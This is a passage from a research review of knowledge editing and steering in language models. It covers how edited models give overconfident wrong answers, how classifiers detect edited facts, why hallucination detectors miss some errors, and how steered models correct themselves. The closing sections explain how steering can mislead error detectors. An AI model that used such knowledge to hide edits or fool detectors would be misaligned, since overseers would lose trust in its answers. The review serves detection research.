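The chosen units may be important for language in general. In OLMo, damage aimed at either type of aphasia led to similarly low scores, so the choice of units did not clearly separate the two. Choosing units in the same way from ordinary conversations would be a useful control. The study shows that two models with equal amounts of damage can behave very differently, but it gives no map of layers.

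### From damaged naming to edited facts

A knowledge edit is targeted in a stricter sense, because it specifies both where to change the model and what the new answer should be. Random noise leaves a matrix's output for a given key unchanged when averaged over many seeds, while a ROME edit shifts that output towards the edit target. Noise can weaken the right answer, but it has no edit target, so errors on a naming test cannot be intrusions. Within a single seed, though, the noise is fixed and could favour one word by chance. If a damaged model called many different objects "ideas", its errors would resemble intrusions. None of these studies reports how often wrong words recur within each seed, which would reveal this pattern.

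Picture naming also uses the same question for every picture, so it cannot show whether a model has retrieved the wrong attribute of the right subject. Asking for the country, city and architect of the same building would show this. When the subject is shown in a picture, models may also retrieve the answer differently, because models like LLaVA do not seem to use the early site of recall, which ROME edits.

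The layer maps also don't predict what an edit will do. ROME usually edits GPT-J about a fifth of the way through its layers. Noise that Yang and colleagues applied at a similar depth in LLaVA mostly left that model unable to answer. But after a single edit, GPT-J still writes fluently and confidently gives "New York" where it does not belong, so the kind of change can matter more than its location.

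The naming studies give a reason to interpret neighbour substitutions cautiously. Mild, untargeted damage can make a model answer "corn" instead of "peas", so when an edited model answers "Spain" instead of "Italy", the cause may only be a general disturbance. To test this, a researcher could take an unedited copy of the model, add random noise of the same size as the edit to the same matrix, and ask both models the same questions. If both answered "Spain" about equally often, a general disturbance would be enough to explain the error.

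## How confident the wrong answers are, and whether they can be detected

Edited models often give wrong answers without assigning them a low probability, because many editing methods make the new answer more probable than the facts the model learned in training. This makes the errors harder to detect, since a low probability would be a useful sign of a wrong answer, whatever caused it.

A model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to an answer, by the certainty it states in words, or by signals in its internal states that a detector, usually a small classifier, uses to predict whether the answer is right. These measures can disagree. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction in models' internal states tracks accuracy well, but the confidence that models express in words lies along another direction, almost at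 right angles to it (cosine similarity below 0.04). Training models to follow instructions also pushes their stated certainty towards the top of the scale. A model can therefore state high certainty in an answer that a detector could identify as probably wrong.

### Edited facts are unusually probable

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, compared the average probability of edited facts with that of facts recalled by unedited models. They tested MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET, a version of ROME that makes many edits at once.

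| Method | Model | Facts in the unedited model | Edited facts | Edited facts with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | GPT-2 XL | 39% | 98% | 47% |
| EMMET | Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 92% | 59% |
| EMMET | Llama 3 (8B) | 49% | 99% | 61% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 39% | 65% | 14% |
| MEMIT | Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 75% | 41% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 (8B) | 49% | 77% | 41% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 39% | 98% | 39% |
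| AlphaEdit | Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 84% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 (8B) | 49% | 75% | 33% |

The editing objective explains the excess confidence. For one prompt, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the edit target. When $p$ is 50 per cent, the target is normally already the model's top answer, but the loss is still 0.69. Raising $p$ to 90 per cent lowers the loss to 0.11, and raising it to 99 per cent lowers it to 0.01, so the optimiser keeps raising $p$ after the edit has succeeded. Ordinary training minimises the same kind of loss, but in training texts "The Eiffel Tower is located in" is followed by "Paris", "France", "the" and other words, which probably keeps the probability of each well below 99 per cent.

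Gupta and colleagues reduce overconfidence with early stopping, which ends the search as soon as the edit target is the most probable token in every context used for the edit. Early stopping also made edits last better. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 with AlphaEdit, the success rate was 88 per cent with early stopping and 73 per cent without it. The score for neighbouring facts rose only from 52.9 to 56.5 per cent, so overconfidence was probably not the main cause of the damage to those facts.

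Intrusions can be as probable as correct answers. After ROME edits, GPT-J gave the edit target a probability of 54 per cent on EVOKE's other questions about the same subject, slightly more than the unedited models in the table give to facts they recall. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a rule that flags improbable answers would miss many intrusions.

#### Overconfident and underconfident at once

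*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) cites a 2025 paper which found that editing leaves models underconfident about the edited facts. This seems to contradict the finding of Gupta and colleagues because the two use different standards. Gupta and colleagues compare a model's confidence in edited facts with its confidence in ordinary ones, whereas a model is underconfident if its probabilities are lower than its accuracy. If a model gives the new answer every time with an average probability of 77 per cent, it is more confident than it is about ordinary facts but still underconfident.

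Anand's own experiment concerns facts that nobody edited. After 1,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Anand asked about 174 other facts that the model had known, placing a passage before each question that either supported or contradicted the model's answer. The model's choice depends on

$$M = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q, c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q, c)$$

where $q$ is the question, $c$ is the passage, $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the remembered answer and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is a competing one. The further $M$ is from zero, the more confident the choice.

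One set of edits, made with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, left its MMLU score unchanged at 62.75 per cent. But among the most confident quarter of its choices, the error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent. Random weight changes of matched size had almost no effect on how well confidence separated right choices from wrong ones. The experiment tests whether a model treats a document as true, not whether it can recall a fact unaided, so it only suggests that confidence would also become less reliable for detecting neighbour substitutions after many edits.

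### Detecting the edit itself

Overconfidence can help reveal an edit. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained a classifier to recognise edited facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using 126 facts, half of them edited. The classifier received the model's final state at the end of the prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The table gives its F1 scores for GPT-J on two datasets. F1 combines the share of edited facts that the classifier finds with the share of the facts it flags that were actually edited, and guessing would score about 50.

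| Method | ZsRE | CounterFact | ZsRE, probabilities only | CounterFact, probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.4 | 89.2 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 75.6 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 81.9 | 76.5 |

For ROME and MEMIT, the probabilities alone were almost enough to recognise an edit. MEND edits were harder to recognise, perhaps because MEND also made unedited facts more probable. Early stopping would presumably make ROME and MEMIT edits harder to recognise too, since it removes much of the excess probability.

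A classifier trained on one model also worked on a version of that model fine-tuned to follow instructions, but its users had to know which editing method to expect. It detects edited facts, which is different from detecting wrong answers. After the Microsoft edit, "Steve Jobs" is the expected answer when the model is asked who founded the company, but an error when it is asked when the company was founded. The test included edited facts only where the edit had succeeded, so the scores do not show whether the classifier would flag an intrusion like this.

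### Errors that look like recalled facts

Detectors of ordinary mistakes have a different weakness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. A model may use the same association to answer correctly that Barack Obama studied in Chicago and wrongly that he was born there.

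To separate such errors from guesses, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's output changed:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,R) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R), \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the output distributions before and after blocking, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An error counted as an associated hallucination if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) answered 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. It gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

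Associated errors were more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues grouped the subjects by Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, 94 per cent of answers were unassociated errors and 1 per cent were associated errors. In the most-viewed group, 34 per cent were unassociated and 14 per cent were associated. Associated errors also resembled correct answers internally. At layer 25, the states from which the model predicted its answers varied widely for both associated errors and correct answers, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. The states for unassociated errors were more alike, with an average of about 0.5, presumably because they reflected the wording of the question more than the person.

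The next table shows how well six signals separated each type of error from correct answers in Llama 3. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more likely to be an error than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| State at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
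| State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to decline questions it had got wrong while keeping its correct answers. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82 per cent of new questions of that type. But it also declined 28 per cent of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5 per cent of those it had answered correctly, so the training did not separate these two groups. Training on associated errors did little better, as the model then declined only 33 per cent of new questions of that type.

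The labelling probably contributes to the contrast. When attention to the subject is blocked, a confident answer tied to the subject changes a lot, while a spread of likely names based mainly on the question's wording changes less. Blocking attention therefore partly sorts the errors by confidence before any detector is applied. The threshold is also strict because it is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it. Some "unassociated" errors may therefore depend on the subject as much as an ordinary correct answer does. In a separate check, Cheang and colleagues corrupted the states at the subject or at the last token instead, and the effects on associated errors and correct answers were again similar.

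#### What "associated" means

An associated hallucination depends on the subject, but the wrong answer need not be a related entity. If a model gives "William Johnston" as the father of an obscure Brenda Johnston, the answer depends on her surname even though the model has no stored facts about her. "Spain" is related to the correct answer "Italy", but a model might give it mainly because the answer should be a country. Neighbour substitutions could therefore be associated or not. Wrong-attribute errors, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace, should mostly be associated.

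The errors also came from four kinds of question and from models that nobody had edited or steered, so applying the pattern to edited models is an inference. Cheang and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral 7B, another open model.

### Certain, wrong and able to answer correctly

A model may be certain of a wrong answer because it never learned the right one, or despite having learned it. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separate certainty from knowledge in *HACK*. They asked models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times and treated a fact as known if all six answers were correct. They then changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate, and looked for new errors.

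Such errors occurred on about 4 to 14 per cent of known facts. For example, Mistral normally placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean but moved it to the Pacific when asked for precise facts. This is a neighbour substitution, since the Pacific would be correct for the Mariana Trench. It also shows that this kind of confusion can occur without any change to the model's weights.

To check their categories, Simhi and colleagues steered the models towards truthful answers. Steering corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on known TriviaQA questions but only 5 to 7 per cent of those on unknown ones. This difference is consistent with the steering vector helping the models access facts rather than supplying them.

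Researchers measured a model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the next most probable token, and how much the meaning varied across sampled answers. For each measure, they set the threshold for high certainty where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors on known facts were above the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These confident errors recurred across prompts more than other errors did, so they were not just noise. Instruction training made the problem worse in Mistral. Before that training, the model gave a probability of at least 50 per cent to about a fifth of its wrong answers, and afterwards it gave at least 90 per cent to about a fifth of them.

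Methods that decline to answer when a model seems uncertain missed many of these cases, partly because Simhi and colleagues had selected the errors for high certainty. Classifiers that use internal states did better, and they improved further when trained on additional confident errors. These results may differ from Cheang and colleagues' because the errors were of different kinds. Simhi and colleagues' models could produce the right answer under another prompt, so their internal states may have contained signs of a failed retrieval. Some of the associated hallucinations in Cheang and colleagues' study may concern facts that Llama 3 never learned.

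### How people notice their own errors

People who call someone by the wrong name often correct themselves at once, but psychologists disagree about how they notice the error. In Willem Levelt's perceptual loop account, speakers check their words with the same comprehension system they use to understand others. They can compare what they meant with their inner speech before saying a word, and with their own voice afterwards.

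In 2011 Nazbanou Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz proposed that speakers can detect likely errors from the process of choosing a word. Normally one word is far more active than the rest. If "cat" and "dog" are almost equally active, the risk of error is high, and the speaker can use this conflict as a warning without knowing which word is right. In *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (2020), Nozari compares this to a smoke detector, which works without any knowledge of what a fire is.

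Studies of aphasia offer some support for this. In 29 people with aphasia, the estimated strength of the connections from meaning to words predicted how often they detected their semantic errors. The strength of the connections from words to sounds predicted how often they detected their sound errors, but not their semantic ones. Comprehension scores did not predict detection of semantic errors either. In another study, which Nozari cites, people with aphasia rejected 38 per cent of their semantic errors without offering a replacement, but only 8 per cent of their sound errors. Someone who says "no, not dog" without finding "cat" has rejected an error in this way, which is consistent with an error signal that does not depend on the right answer.

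Ardi Roelofs, who defends the comprehension account, objects in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (2020) that these patients seem to have rejected words after saying them aloud. They could have detected the errors by hearing themselves, whereas the conflict account is about an internal error signal. Nozari replies that if the patients were only listening to the finished word, their detection of each kind of error should not be linked so specifically to one set of connections. Roelofs maintains in a rejoinder, *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* (2020), that the comprehension account is still viable, and the dispute is unsettled.

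In language models, the gap in probability between the top two tokens is a close counterpart to the conflict between a speaker's candidate words, with a smaller gap meaning more conflict. The conflict account predicts that this signal should fail when an edit raises a wrong answer such as "Steve Jobs" to 98 per cent, because almost no conflict is left to detect. In speakers, damage can also make conflict a less useful sign of error, because weak connections bring all the candidates closer together and conflict is high even when the speaker is right.

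### Self-correction during steering

Some steered models can detect that their answers have gone wrong. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 requests for explanations while steering them towards unrelated topics by adding one sparse-autoencoder feature at every token. They adjusted the feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A separate language model checked the responses for explicit restarts and scored each attempt.

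In one case, the researchers asked Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and started again. The judge raised its score from 0 to 75, though the new answer included an irrelevant law of optics. Llama 3.3 restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered responses and improved in 3.8 per cent. The improvement rate was below 1 per cent in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and three Gemma 2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion). None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. The models differ in training as well as size, so size may not explain the gap.

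#### The internal features

McKenzie and colleagues compared matched questions and answers with shuffled pairs and found 26 features in Llama 3.3 that might contribute to the restarts. Setting these features to zero lowered the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent and the improvement rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Removing random features with similar activity did not lower the improvement rate. The 26 features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in responses without a restart.

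The set therefore contributes to self-correction, but most restarts still happened without it. The features are also mixed, and about half were less active on off-topic text in the original comparison. McKenzie and colleagues do not claim to have found a dedicated monitoring circuit.

Another experiment shows that the model can detect the problem from the text alone. The researchers gave an unsteered copy of Llama 3.3 the off-topic beginning of a steered response and let it continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95 per cent of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50 per cent under steering. This resembles a speaker hearing an error after saying it, though the mechanisms may differ.

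The text may not explain all of the recovery. Under continued steering, responses scored 8.7 with no text to build on, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction may provide more useful context than the ordinary passage, or restarting may engage other processes that counteract the steering vector.

Telling Llama 3.3 to stop if it went off topic raised the restart rate to 31.7 per cent and the improvement rate to 14.8 per cent. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed.

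These models had drifted to another topic, which is easier to spot than one wrong name. A model steered to place the Louvre in Rome stays on topic, and if it answers in one word, it has no later text in which to correct the error. Self-correction should therefore be less common for substitution errors than these rates suggest, especially when the wrong answer fits the question.

### Which substitution errors a detector should catch

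No study appears to have tested detectors on each type of wrong answer that edited and steered models give, so the expectations in this table are inferences from separate findings on editing, steering and ordinary mistakes.

| Error | What should give it away | What would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion after an edit | An unusually high probability, or an answer of the wrong type | A rule that flags only low probability |
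| Intrusion under steering | The same name in answer to unrelated questions | A check of one answer at a time |
| Reversion | A record of what the edit was meant to change | Most detectors based on internal states |
| Neighbour substitution from a weakened signal | A narrow lead, or different names when the question is repeated | A single measure of certainty, when the model is confidently wrong |
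| Wrong-attribute error | A check against an outside source | Probability, and most detectors based on internal states |

A reversion should be hard to detect because the model is recalling a fact it learned, possibly through its usual mechanism. If the edit was counterfactual, the reverted answer is true, so a detector would be right not to flag it. The model's states also need not contain any record of the answer the editor wanted.

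Wrong-attribute errors should be hard to detect because, as Cheang and colleagues explain, the model has retrieved something about the right subject. The associated errors in their study resemble the extraction failures that Yu and colleagues found in unmodified models, where the subject was strongly linked to both the right and the wrong answer. Neighbour substitutions should be easier to detect when the model gives several candidates similar probabilities. But in the damaged LLaVA model, a classifier could never pick out semantic errors from the shape of the output distribution, so this signal is likely to be unreliable for single answers.

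Steering can also change the signal that a detector relies on. For example, a detector might treat weak activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku's "known answer" features as a sign that the answer is a guess. If steering turns those features up, as in the question about Michael Batkin, the detector could misclassify the guess as a known answer. A detector that worked well on the original model would therefore need retesting with the steering vector in place.
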